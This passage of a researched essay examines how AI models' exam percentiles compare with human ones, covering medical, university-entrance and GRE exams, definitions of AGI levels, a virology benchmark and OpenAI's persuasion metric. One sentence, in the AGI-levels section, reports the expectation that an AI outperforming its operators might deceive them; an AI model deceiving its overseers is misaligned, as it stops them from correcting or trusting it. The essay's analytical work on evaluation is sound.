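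One of the study's checks suggests this happened. The correlation was also 0.40 with only one configuration of each of the four models. Eight more independent examinees should have raised it by averaging out some of the luck, but adding the other eight configurations left it unchanged.

Extending the rough calculation gives an estimate of the effect's size. If models share people's order of difficulty exactly and have 13 times people's odds of answering each question correctly, twelve independent examinees would all get the same 48 or so hard questions right, close to the simulation's 51. Three independent examinees would all get the same 150 or so right, and their results would have a correlation of about 0.40 with human facility. Both figures for three examinees match the real panel's almost exactly.

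The difference between 0.40 and 0.63 is therefore weaker evidence against a single ability than it first appears, though it isn't evidence for one either. Models trained on similar text may share knowledge gaps that people don't have, and this would produce much the same data. Distinguishing the two explanations would require many separately trained models, preferably ones that make more mistakes.

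The models' wrong answers were fairly similar to people's. When a configuration made a mistake, it chose the wrong option most popular with people 63.7% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have given 33%, and choosing in proportion to their popularity with people would have given 64.9%, which is not detectably different from the observed rate.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues had only totals for each question, not individual candidates' answers, so they could not formally test measurement invariance. They did not check whether the models had seen similar questions in training, and they ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much its answers vary. They conclude that a model's high score is not equivalent to a person's as evidence of professional competence, but add that nothing in the study invalidates the exams for people.

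The ceiling also limits comparisons between models. The six GPT-5.2 configurations scored within eight questions of each other out of 839, all far above the average candidate. Percentiles would have placed them all at or near the top of the medical candidates, leaving newer models almost no room to rank higher.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

An exam that is too easy for models can still separate them if it requires them to make no mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variations.

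The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries, but averaged 85.8% on the main measure, the share of families that a model gets completely right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model has to answer each of a family's four variants correctly four times, so a single mistake in 16 answers loses the family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the main measure. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% on the main measure, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

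Repeated chances to fail account for most of the drop from about 97% to 85.8%. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would complete only 61% of families. The leading models did much better because their errors were concentrated in particular families, and they got most of the other families right every time.

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models' single-attempt scores. That average can't fairly be compared with the 85.8% score, which was based on four attempts at each question, so the results don't show that people are more reliable.

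The choice of questions also exaggerates the contrast. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries and at least three of four human raters had got it right. Even if questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models, this rule would select some easy ones that a strong model had failed by chance. We therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how often models fail easy questions in general.

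Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the main types were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures imply that models failed image questions at least about twice as often as text questions, even allowing for the fact that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

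The Spanish exams gave a similar result. On the medical exam, where the researchers supplied the images, the configurations got 89.9% of image questions right and 96.6% of the others. After adjusting for how hard each question was for people, the odds of a correct answer were still only a third as high for image questions. Measurement invariance rules out this kind of difference, which, unlike the overall correlation, has an obvious explanation. However, there were only 24 image questions, and the same few models answered all of them.

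The models answered image questions on the nursing and pharmacy exams without the images, and their accuracy on those questions fell to 71.2%. Some of the disagreement about difficulty in the study therefore reflects how the researchers gave the exams rather than the models' ability.

This evidence makes it doubtful that we can rank both people and models on a single scale of ability. In current models, interpreting images and reasoning about text are at least partly separate abilities, and a model's total score doesn't show which of the two led it to lose marks.

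The same exam score may not mean the same ability in a model and a person, especially for skills the exam doesn't test. Examiners don't need to check whether a surgeon can count the instruments on a tray, because practically everyone who can pass the exam can do that too. The score is evidence of such skills only because people who can pass usually have them. A model with the same score may lack some of them.

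### True about scores, silent about competence

A percentile can still be correct as the share of people a model outscored, even if the model lacks the ability the exam was meant to measure. Even Sühr and colleagues, who want to stop evaluating AI with human tests, accept that comparing models' scores with people's can offer valuable insights into what models can do.

An exam board worried about cheating only needs to know where a candidate who secretly copied a model's answers would rank. The 2026 Spanish results are alarming for such a board whether or not GPT-5.2 understands medicine, and whether or not the questions that candidates found hard were also hard for it.

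A hospital deciding whether to let a model advise on treatment needs to know how the model does with real patients. A rank among exam candidates can help predict that only when combined with further evidence. The same is true for people, just as the bar exam is a weak proxy for legal work. But a doctor who takes a specialty exam has also been through medical school and treated patients under supervision, so the exam is never the only evidence of the doctor's ability.

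A very high score makes it more certain how many people a model outscored, but not how competent it is. A model that gets 202 of 203 questions right will outrank nearly everyone, and the order of difficulty hardly matters because there are almost no wrong answers to explain. The order matters much more for a middling score, like GPT-4's in surgery, because two examinees with the same total may know largely different things.

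Sühr and colleagues are right that a human exam alone can't establish that a model has a human trait. But their demand for full invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same ability in models and people, would be excessive if it applied to every use of a score. If a developer reports that a model outscored 90% of a named group on a named exam, others can check that claim. The developer needs a test of invariance to claim that the model is as good a doctor as the people at that rank.

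## University entrance exams: from a low mark with a high rank to a perfect mark

India's JEE Advanced selects students for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most competitive engineering colleges. Researchers credited GPT-4 with about a fifth of the marks on the 2023 exam, which still ranked it above at least 80% of candidates. By late 2026, a model was getting full marks on parts of South Korea's university entrance exam, and its rank on those parts depends on how many students also get full marks.

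### From 49 marks to the top fifth

Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, compared GPT-4 with human candidates on the June 2023 paper, which was too recent for the model to have trained on. The paper had 102 questions worth 360 marks. They left out the 37 questions with images and gave GPT-4 the other 65, worth 229 marks. It got 49 marks, which they scaled up to the full exam:

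49 × 360 / 229 = 77

According to Arora and colleagues, candidates needed about 97 marks to be in the top 10% and about 70 to be in the top 20%, so they placed GPT-4, with 77 marks, around the 80th to 90th percentile. It was probably closer to the 80th, since its mark was about 7 above the top-20% cutoff and 20 below the top-10% cutoff.

The scaling assumes that GPT-4 would have done as well on the image questions as on the rest. The image questions were worth 131 marks, and GPT-4's projected total includes 28 of those marks. It needed 21 of them to reach the 80th percentile. With none, its total would have been 49, well below that threshold.

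The models in the Spanish medical exam did worse on image questions, so 28 may be too generous. But over the eight years of exam papers that Arora and colleagues collected, more of the image questions were in physics and chemistry than in mathematics, GPT-4's weakest subject. GPT-4's place in the top fifth is plausible but far from certain.

Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in Poland and didn't calculate a rank. In *LLMzSzŁ*, they tested models only on the closed questions from national exams, while the published student results also cover open questions. In the 2023 biology exam, students averaged 26% and the models scored 77%. The researchers list the mismatch as a limitation and suggest that harder open questions may explain why students' marks had fallen since 2015 while the models' had not.

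### When to leave a blank

JEE Advanced deducts marks for wrong answers, so a good candidate needs to know when to skip a question. On a multiple-choice question with one correct option, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1. Where several options are correct, choosing all of them earns 4 marks, choosing only some of them earns 1 mark for each one chosen, and including any wrong option loses 2.

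GPT-4 was bad at deciding which questions to skip. When Arora and colleagues told it the marking scheme and allowed it to skip questions, its total on all their multiple-choice questions fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. It gained fewer marks for right answers and lost more for wrong ones.

They then had GPT-4 answer each question eight times and based the final answer on how often it chose each option, instead of leaving the decision to the model. If a question could have several correct options, they kept only those that appeared in at least six of the eight answers. They had chosen this threshold using papers from 2016 to 2021. On the multiple-choice questions from 2022 and 2023, this method raised the total from 69 marks to 72, compared with 66 for a single attempt at each question.

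The 77 marks include this help, so the rank describes GPT-4 plus a procedure that no candidate could use. The effect is modest, but GPT-4 was only 7 marks above the cutoff for the top fifth. Arora and colleagues also call the comparison "slightly flawed" because people sit the exam under time pressure.

### How a fifth of the marks outranks most candidates

A score of 77 out of 360 is 21%, but it ranks high because most people score lower on this exam. The official results from JEE (Advanced) (2023) list 180,372 candidates who sat both papers. About four fifths of them scored below 70, and the highest score was 341.

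To enter, candidates must first place in roughly the top 250,000 of the more than a million people who take another national exam, JEE Main. Their marks are therefore low mainly because the exam paper is difficult.

Candidates' marks are much closer together at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A tenth of candidates, about 18,000 people, scored between 70 and 97, a range of 27 marks. The top tenth scored between 97 and 341, a range of 244 marks. GPT-4 was 20 marks below the 90th percentile and 264 marks below the best candidate, so "top 20%" makes it seem much closer to the best students than it was.

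GPT-4 would also have missed the main qualifying mark. To get onto the common rank list, a candidate needed at least 86 marks in total and 8 in each subject. A total of 77 was exactly the minimum for two of the lists for groups with reserved places.

A mark of 77 would have been enough for the common list a year earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Cut Off Scores, Qualifying Candidates See Significant Rise In JEE Advanced 2023* (2023) reports that the list required 15.28% of the marks in 2022, or 55 out of 360, compared with 23.89% in 2023. An exam official quoted in Careers360's *JEE Advanced Result 2023* (2023) attributed the high cut-off to a smaller share of negative marking and more questions without a penalty, which encouraged students to attempt them.

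The qualifying mark also depends on the other candidates. The exam's chairperson told The Free Press Journal that there must be twice as many qualifiers as places, and that the organisers set the requirements accordingly. We can't tell how much physics, chemistry and mathematics GPT-4 knew from its percentile or its failure to make the common list. The 49 marks on 65 known questions are better evidence.

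### 708 marks and no published rank

China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, provides a case near the top of the scale. In June 2026, a Guangzhou newspaper's education institute gave that year's papers to eight models. 羊城晚报's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark-X2 tied for first in the physics track, with 708 marks out of 750. (The newspaper's English name is the Yangcheng Evening News.)

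According to the newspaper, a score of 708 would put both models among the candidates whose results Guangdong withholds. Chinese provinces hide the results of their very top candidates to discourage publicity about them. The newspaper doesn't give the lowest score withheld, so readers can't convert 708 to a percentile.

The 2025 results give some idea of how high a score of 708 would rank in 2026. Admissions figures from Beijing Normal University (北京师范大学, *2026年在广东本科招生计划及2025年各专业录取分数*, 2026) show that in Guangdong's physics track in 2025, a score of 621 ranked 13,377th and a score of 639 ranked 6,296th. Each mark in that range was worth nearly 400 places on average. A score of 708 is another 69 marks higher, so few candidates can have scored above it, although the 2026 papers may have been easier or harder.

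The models' exam differed slightly from the candidates'. The newspaper rebuilt the questions by cross-checking versions circulating online, and warns that they may differ from the real papers. It had no complete Guangdong geography paper, so it used Shandong's, which affects only the history track. For the physics track, it added up the scores in Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology, the combination most candidates choose.

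Guangdong also converts candidates' chemistry and biology marks according to their rank in the subject. The newspaper describes no such step for the models, so their 708 may not be on the same scale as a candidate's total.

Two experienced teachers marked the essays and worked solutions independently and blind. The models' marks for the Chinese essay ranged from 53 to 57, and one essay lost a mark for being 1,228 characters long. Spark-X2 got 15 out of 17 on the hardest mathematics problem, where the markers objected to a symbol from university mathematics. A slightly different judgement on any of these answers could have broken the tie at 708. The newspaper doesn't report how often the two teachers disagreed.

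The reporter warns against equating a model's 700 marks with a student's, because the student's score also reflects years of study and composure under pressure.

### 74 questions out of 74

South Korea held its College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) on 19 November 2026. The next day, Jung (2026) reported in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* that Claude Opus 5.5 had correctly answered all 74 questions the Korea Times gave it, 28 in English reading and 46 in mathematics. The newspaper checked the answers against the official keys.

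The test left out the English listening questions. In mathematics, students answer a common section and one of three electives, 30 questions in all, while Claude answered the common section and all three electives. Claude also used Python code to check two of its answers, which students can't do.

The free version of Perplexity got 71 questions right. It skipped two because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the uploaded files, so those two lost marks are weak evidence of its ability in English or mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT got all the English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Of the other 14, it marked 12 answers as unconfirmed and got two wrong. Jung cautions that this was not a controlled ranking, since timings were approximate and the models had different settings and tools.

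There is no percentile for English, because the exam body gives the top grade to everyone who scores at least 90 out of 100, however many students that is. It also grades Korean history and the second foreign languages, including classical Chinese, against fixed standards. *국어 1등급컷 129∼131점·수학 127∼131점…영어 8% 전망* (송, 2026), a forecast the news agency Newspim published after the exam, gives expected top-grade cut-offs for Korean and mathematics as standard scores, which depend on how other students did. For English, it gives only the share of students expected to get the top grade, 8%. Claude's English answers don't earn a grade, because they don't cover the listening questions.

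Mathematics does have ranks, but official results are not due until 11 December. The top grade goes to about the top 4% of students, and early estimates in the newspaper Segye Ilbo put the cutoff at between 84 and 90 marks out of 100 (송, 2026, *1등급 커트라인, 국어 90∼95점, 수학 84∼90점… 지난해보다 올라*). Claude's full marks are well inside that grade, but its exact percentile will depend on how many students also got full marks.

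A model that gets a perfect mark on one attempt may still make mistakes on others. If it answers 46 questions in a row correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would get about two questions wrong on a typical 30-question paper. No question is worth more than 4 marks, so it would still score at least 92 and get the top grade.

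### The percentile of a perfect GRE score

An exam has a ceiling when people or models of different ability all get its top score. They then share the same percentile rank. If t percent of the comparison group got the top score, that rank is 100 − t, 100 − t/2 or 100, depending on the rule for ties.

Scores on the Quantitative section of the GRE are especially crowded at the top. In ETS's table for test-takers from 2012 to 2015, a perfect 170 was at the 97th percentile, meaning that 97% of them scored lower. It fell to the 96th in ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* for 2014–17, the 92nd in the 2024 edition and the 91st in the 2025 edition. Test Ninjas' *GRE Score Percentile Calculator* (2026) lists the latest figure as the 89th.

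| Test-takers from | Percentile of a perfect 170 | If half of the ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | 97th | 98.5th |
| 2014–17 | 96th | 98th |
| 2020–23 | 92nd | 96th |
| 2021–24 | 91st | 95.5th |
| 2022–25 | 89th | 94.5th |

Under ETS's rule, a model that gets a perfect score today can't rank above the 89th percentile, although the same score would have put it at the 97th a decade ago. The percentile fell because the group of test-takers changed. According to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), ETS adjusts for differences in difficulty, so a given score reflects the same level of performance whenever someone takes the exam.

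Test Ninjas thinks the main reason for the decline is that many graduate programmes no longer require the GRE, which leaves mostly confident candidates. The drop in the number of people taking the Quantitative section, from about 1.73 million in 2014–17 to 930,000 in 2021–24, fits that explanation. About 84,000 of the later group got a perfect score.

A perfect score in Verbal Reasoning is at the 99th percentile, higher than a perfect score in Quantitative. A model with full marks in both sections would therefore look better at verbal reasoning than at mathematics, even though neither score shows the limit of its ability. Z-scores have the same problem. For people who took the exam in 2021–24, the highest possible z-score is 1.26 standard deviations above the mean in Quantitative and 2.26 in Verbal.

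The crowding also means that small mistakes can lower a percentile sharply. A Quantitative score of 169 was at the same percentile as 170 in 2012–15, but in the 2025 table it is five percentile points below 170, at the 86th, and 168 is at the 81st. The section has only 27 questions, so one careless error could lower a model's rank by five percentile points or more. Luck therefore affects ranks more at the top than in the middle, where one scaled point is worth about three percentile points, whereas on a bell-shaped distribution it affects them least near the top.

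### Ranks after saturation

When a model gets a perfect score, its percentile still shows how rare that score is among people. About one in nine GRE test-takers gets a perfect Quantitative score. Perfect scores on the whole CSAT are far rarer. *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* (Jung, 2026), in the Korea Times, reports that at least three students are believed to have one this year. Roughly 540,000 sat the exam, according to *국어 쉬워지고 수학 까다로워… 최대 규모 ‘사탐런’ 변수로* (김 and 이, 2026). If a model matched those three students in every subject, the rule for ties would hardly change its percentile, whereas on the GRE the rule changes the percentile of a perfect Quantitative score by as much as 11 points.

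Some of the human scores may now come from AI, though, which would make the comparison less reliable. The top scorer in South Korea's national tax accountant exam has admitted to cheating with AI, and the government plans to check AI services' logs and telecommunications records. The education ministry recorded 111 violations involving electronic devices at this year's CSAT. Even if all of them had involved AI, they would barely affect percentiles in a group of 540,000, but one undetected cheat could noticeably change a count of three perfect scorers.

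Once several models have all beaten the best person, their ranks can't put them in order, but their marks sometimes can, as at the informatics olympiad. The top candidate in JEE Advanced scored 332 out of 360 in 2025 and 330 in 2026, according to JEE (Advanced) (2025, 2026). That left 28 marks above the top candidate's score in 2025 and 30 in 2026.

When models also reach the top of the mark scale, only a harder or more finely graded exam can separate them. For example, the top score on the old Quantitative scale of the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, was 51. The *GMAT Score Concordance Table* (2026) from GMAC, which runs the exam, matches 51 to both 89 and 90 on the new scale, which are at the 96.6th and 100th percentiles. Candidates who would have tied on the old scale can therefore be more than three percentile points apart on the new one.

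## Percentiles as thresholds for general and dangerous capability

People also use percentiles as thresholds for classifying AI systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind have defined levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks, by the percentage of skilled adults a system outperforms. Developers judging whether a model could help someone misuse biology rely partly on a test in which one model outscored 94% of virologists. OpenAI has described persuasiveness above the 95th percentile of humans as superhuman. An error of five percentile points may be harmless in a description of a model, but near a threshold it can change the model's category.

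### Who are the skilled adults?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, wanted a common scale for AI, like the levels of driving automation. They grade a system's performance and separately record whether it handles one clearly defined task or a wide range of non-physical tasks. A Level 1 system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels use percentiles, which the last two columns of the table below convert into shares of people and z-scores on a normal curve.

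| Level | Requirement | Skilled adults between this level and the next | z-score at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 40% | 0 |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | 9% | 1.28 |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | 1% | 2.33 |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | None | No fixed value |

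The skilled adults are people who have the skill in question. For example, Morris and colleagues would rank a system's English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. A restriction like this is necessary because almost anyone who speaks Finnish is above the 99th percentile of the world's adults in Finnish.

But for most skills, it's unclear who counts as skilled. "Skilled programmers" could mean everyone who has finished a beginners' course or only people who program for a living. The paper sets no minimum, and its examples don't supply one. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at the Expert level because its images are better than "most people are able to draw". Most people don't draw well, so a system could fit that description and still be far below the 90th percentile of people who draw well.

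The comparison group has also shifted as other researchers have cited the levels. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) bases its definition of AGI on Level 4, but requires capabilities that "reach 99% of human experts". If experts are the best tenth of skilled adults, a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults outperforms nine of every ten experts, so it is only at the 90th percentile of experts. A system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults doesn't outperform any experts. GPT-4's bar exam percentile likewise fell when Martínez limited the comparison group to people who had passed.

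*From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with median human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. Read literally, that is the median of everyone, not of skilled adults. The median adult probably can't program at all, so a model that wrote one working ten-line program would meet the threshold for programming. It would have to do much more to match the median skilled programmer. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a third comparison, a "well-educated adult".

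The same system can therefore meet one of these definitions but not another. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* described current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### Ordered levels, unequal steps

Going from Competent to Expert means overtaking 40% of skilled adults, while going from Expert to Exceptional means overtaking another 9%. On a normal curve, the two steps are much closer in size, at 1.28 and 1.04 standard deviations.

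The step from Exceptional to Superhuman has no fixed size because it depends on how skilled the best person is. If skill is normally distributed, the best of a thousand people would typically be a little over 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million nearly 5. The Superhuman threshold therefore tends to rise as more people take up a skill, even if the average stays the same.

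Percentile scales stop at the best human. Morris and colleagues put the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at Level 5, and a much stronger program would also be at Level 5. They put an earlier program, Deep Blue, at Level 4, although it beat the reigning world champion in a 1997 match. Near the top, a system's level can depend on how one or two people would do against it.

The levels are a proper use of an ordinal scale even though the steps between them are unequal, because each level records only whether a system has passed a threshold. Averaging a system's levels across tasks would be a mistake, as would treating a rise from Level 2 to Level 3 as the same amount of progress as a rise from Level 3 to Level 4. Morris and colleagues do neither, and they warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear.

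Using the levels to predict risk is harder to justify, because the thresholds would have to fall where the risks change. Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and job losses at the Expert level. A percentile among skilled adults is a sensible guide to these effects, since employers choose between a system and the people who could do the work. Morris and colleagues also expect many extreme risks to emerge at the two highest levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators might deceive them. The operators are a more relevant comparison group for that risk than all skilled adults, and the risk need not change at the 99th percentile.

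The levels of general AI are also hard to apply because Morris and colleagues didn't propose a set of tasks or decide what share of them a system must pass. They suggested only that the share will be very high but probably not 100%.

### Above the median on ten abilities

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing tests. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving a system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The norm group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group is much more clearly defined than "skilled adults", but it is a different group and includes many people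 with no training in a particular skill.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer people on all ten at once. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only one person in 1,024 on all ten if the faculties were unrelated. It would outperform one in 11 if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5.

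Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would "match almost anyone from the human sample". The difference is smaller here. One percent of people would still outperform the system on any given faculty, so between 1% and 10% would outperform it on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues consider a stricter test, in which a system would have to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum depends on a single person, and a larger sample will often include someone better.

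*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, uses standard deviations instead. It proposes a measure of how uneven a model's abilities are compared with people's. The method calculates a z-score for each task and cuts off extreme values, for example at 3 standard deviations above or below the human mean. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across tasks. The paper illustrates it with AIME, a school mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning. The last column below adds the z-score of a perfect result.

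| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 15 (z = 2.50) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 100% (z = 1.57) |

The index falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Morris and colleagues interpret as the model's abilities becoming more even. But a perfect score is a z-score of 2.50 on one test and only 1.57 on the other, ARC-AGI-1, so a model that answered everything correctly would have an index of 0.47 and still count as somewhat uneven. No model could reach 2.33, the z-score of the 99th percentile on a normal curve, on ARC-AGI-1. Morris and colleagues use the numbers only to illustrate the method and don't endorse these particular tests.

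### Outscoring 94% of virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, developed it because such help could speed up vaccine research but also help someone misuse viruses. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

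To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert questions from the areas the expert had named as strengths. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

This norm group is unusual because its members took different exams. Matching the questions to the experts makes the comparison harder for the model, which is compared with each expert on that expert's own subject. It also makes the 94% more trustworthy than the gap between o3's average of 43.8% and the experts' average of 22.1%, because o3's average covers the whole test and the experts' average covers only the questions they received.

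SecureBio doesn't give the number of experts in the baseline, but its percentages narrow down the possibilities. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th. In a panel of 36, the three models would have outscored 34, 29 and 27 experts (94%, 81% and 75%). Leaving ties aside, the only other panel sizes up to 40 that fit all three figures are 16 and 32.

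With 36 experts, each person is worth 2.8 percentile points. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentile rank gives

√(0.944 × 0.056 / 36) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentile points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 87% to 102%, which is impossible at the top. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which, as Oosterhuis and colleagues explain, works poorly when a proportion is close to 0 or 1.

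A better method is to find which true percentages could plausibly have produced 34 out of 36. If o3 outscored 82% of all such experts, the standard error for a panel of 36 would be √(0.82 × 0.18 / 36), or 6.4 points, and the observed 94.4% would be just within 1.96 standard errors. The highest true percentage that fits is about 98%. The same method gives wider intervals for the other two models.

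| Model | Score on the whole test | Experts outscored | Number, if the panel had 36 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 34 | 82–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 29 | 65–90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% | 27 | 59–86% |

The panel is large enough to show that o3 beat the typical expert, since even the lowest value for o3 is far above 50%, but too small to show whether o3 was above the 90th percentile, DeepMind's threshold for its Expert level. Reducing the standard error to one percentile point would require about 500 experts.

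These intervals assume that the panel is a random sample of virologists. SecureBio recruited many of its participants at a conference of the American Society for Virology and others by email, and volunteers may be better or worse than average. The intervals also leave out chance variation in each expert's score, which matters more because each expert answered only part of the test.

Oosterhuis and colleagues show how luck in a person's score and sampling error in the norms can make a classification uncertain. In their example, the manual for a children's test describes a score below the 5th percentile as a significant deficit in social skills. At face value, one five-year-old boy scores just below that threshold and another just above it. After allowing for both kinds of error, the researchers could no longer tell which side of the threshold either boy was on.

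### The virology test in risk assessments

According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the test is one of the three public benchmarks developers use most often to assess biological risk. Developers mostly compare a model with the experts' average and don't require a particular percentile.

Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from doing worse than "world-class experts" on the test to comfortably exceeding them. The phrase "world-class experts" overstates what is known about the comparison group. The virologists SecureBio recruited to write questions needed only one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. SecureBio doesn't describe the baseline panel's experience separately.

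Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, also includes a virology test with images. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require stricter protections, known as ASL-3, and released it with those protections. Anthropic had many other kinds of evidence, including trials of how much the model helped people and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it.

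The panel's size matters most for models close to the experts' average. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its model was roughly on par with the experts. If a model outscored exactly 18 of 36 experts, the 95% interval for its true percentile would run from 34% to 66%, too wide to tell whether it was better than the typical expert. The report also used only the 101 questions without images, so an average from experts who also answered image questions may not be the right baseline.

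The format of the questions can also change a score. In December 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a document on the model's tests and risks, reported that o1 scored 59% on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with a single correct option, so the score does not show that o1 did better than the newer o3, which later scored 43.8%. o1's score can be compared with the experts' 22.1% only if the experts answered the same questions in the same format.

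Newer models also do well on tests of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam among the highest-performing models on the virology test. On a related test about human pathogens, Beam came first of 13 models with 61%. The lowest-scoring model got 48.3%, compared with 31% for the experts, though the experts again answered only part of the test.

*Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't rank the models among experts, and such ranks would add little. If o3 outscored 34 of 36 experts, a better model could overtake only two more. The scores can still rise, although SecureBio has found a few cases where models consistently disagree with the answer key. It also questions how long expert knowledge will remain a reliable standard.

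A rank among experts also doesn't measure danger directly. SecureBio notes that the test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A risk assessment has to determine how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Outscoring virologists is evidence that the model could replace some expert advice, but not that a beginner could carry out that advice.

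### OpenAI's persuasion percentile

OpenAI tested models' persuasiveness using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and others try to change their mind. According to the o1 system card, OpenAI collected posts and persuasive replies written by people, and had models reply to the same posts. Evaluators saw a post with one reply, either a person's or a model's, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

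The resulting "percentile" is the probability that a random reply from the model gets a higher rating than a random human reply. OpenAI scored o1 and three other models at about 80–90%, and described anything above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance". It rated o1's persuasion risk as medium, partly because the model did not outperform top human writers.

The probability compares replies, not users, so it does not support Ars Technica's later headline, "OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users". Ranking a model among users would require averaging the ratings of each person's replies, averaging the model's ratings, and counting how many people had a lower average than the model.

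The two measures differ because a person's replies vary in quality and evaluators vary in what they find persuasive. If all Reddit users were equally persuasive on average and a model were somewhat better, the model would rank above 100% of users on average persuasiveness. But it might win only 82% of comparisons between single replies, because some of its replies would be weak and some of theirs strong.

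For a less extreme example, suppose that differences between writers account for a quarter of the variance in the ratings of human replies, that the model's ratings vary as much as one person's do, and that everything follows a normal curve. An 82% chance of winning a single comparison would then put the model's average at the 99th percentile of writers. A 95% chance would leave only about one writer in 150,000 above it. A 38% chance, the figure Ars Technica gives for ChatGPT-3.5, would put it at the 21st percentile. The chance of winning equals the percentile only if ratings don't vary from one reply to the next for any given writer or for the model.

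We therefore can't tell from the probability whether a model outperforms top human writers. In the second example, a model well below the 95% threshold is better than 99% of writers.

The five-point rating scale is also a problem because it will produce many ties. OpenAI defines the percentile by how often the model's reply is rated more persuasive, and doesn't mention ties. If people and a model both got each of the five ratings equally often, the model would be rated higher in 40% of comparisons, lower in 40% and the same in 20%. If ties don't count in the model's favor, ChatGPT-3.5's 38% could therefore mean that it was almost as persuasive as people.

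Ties also limit how high a model can score. A model that got a 5 every time could not beat a human reply that also got a 5, so if more than 5% of the human replies got a 5, no model could reach the 95% threshold. If ties counted as half a win, the threshold would be out of reach only if more than 10% of the human replies got a 5. This limit may well matter here, since OpenAI chose human replies that were already persuasive.

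That choice also means the comparison group isn't a random sample of Reddit users. A model would probably do better against ordinary replies. But the evaluators rated how persuasive a reply seemed, whereas on the forum, the person who posted the opinion decides whether a reply has changed it.

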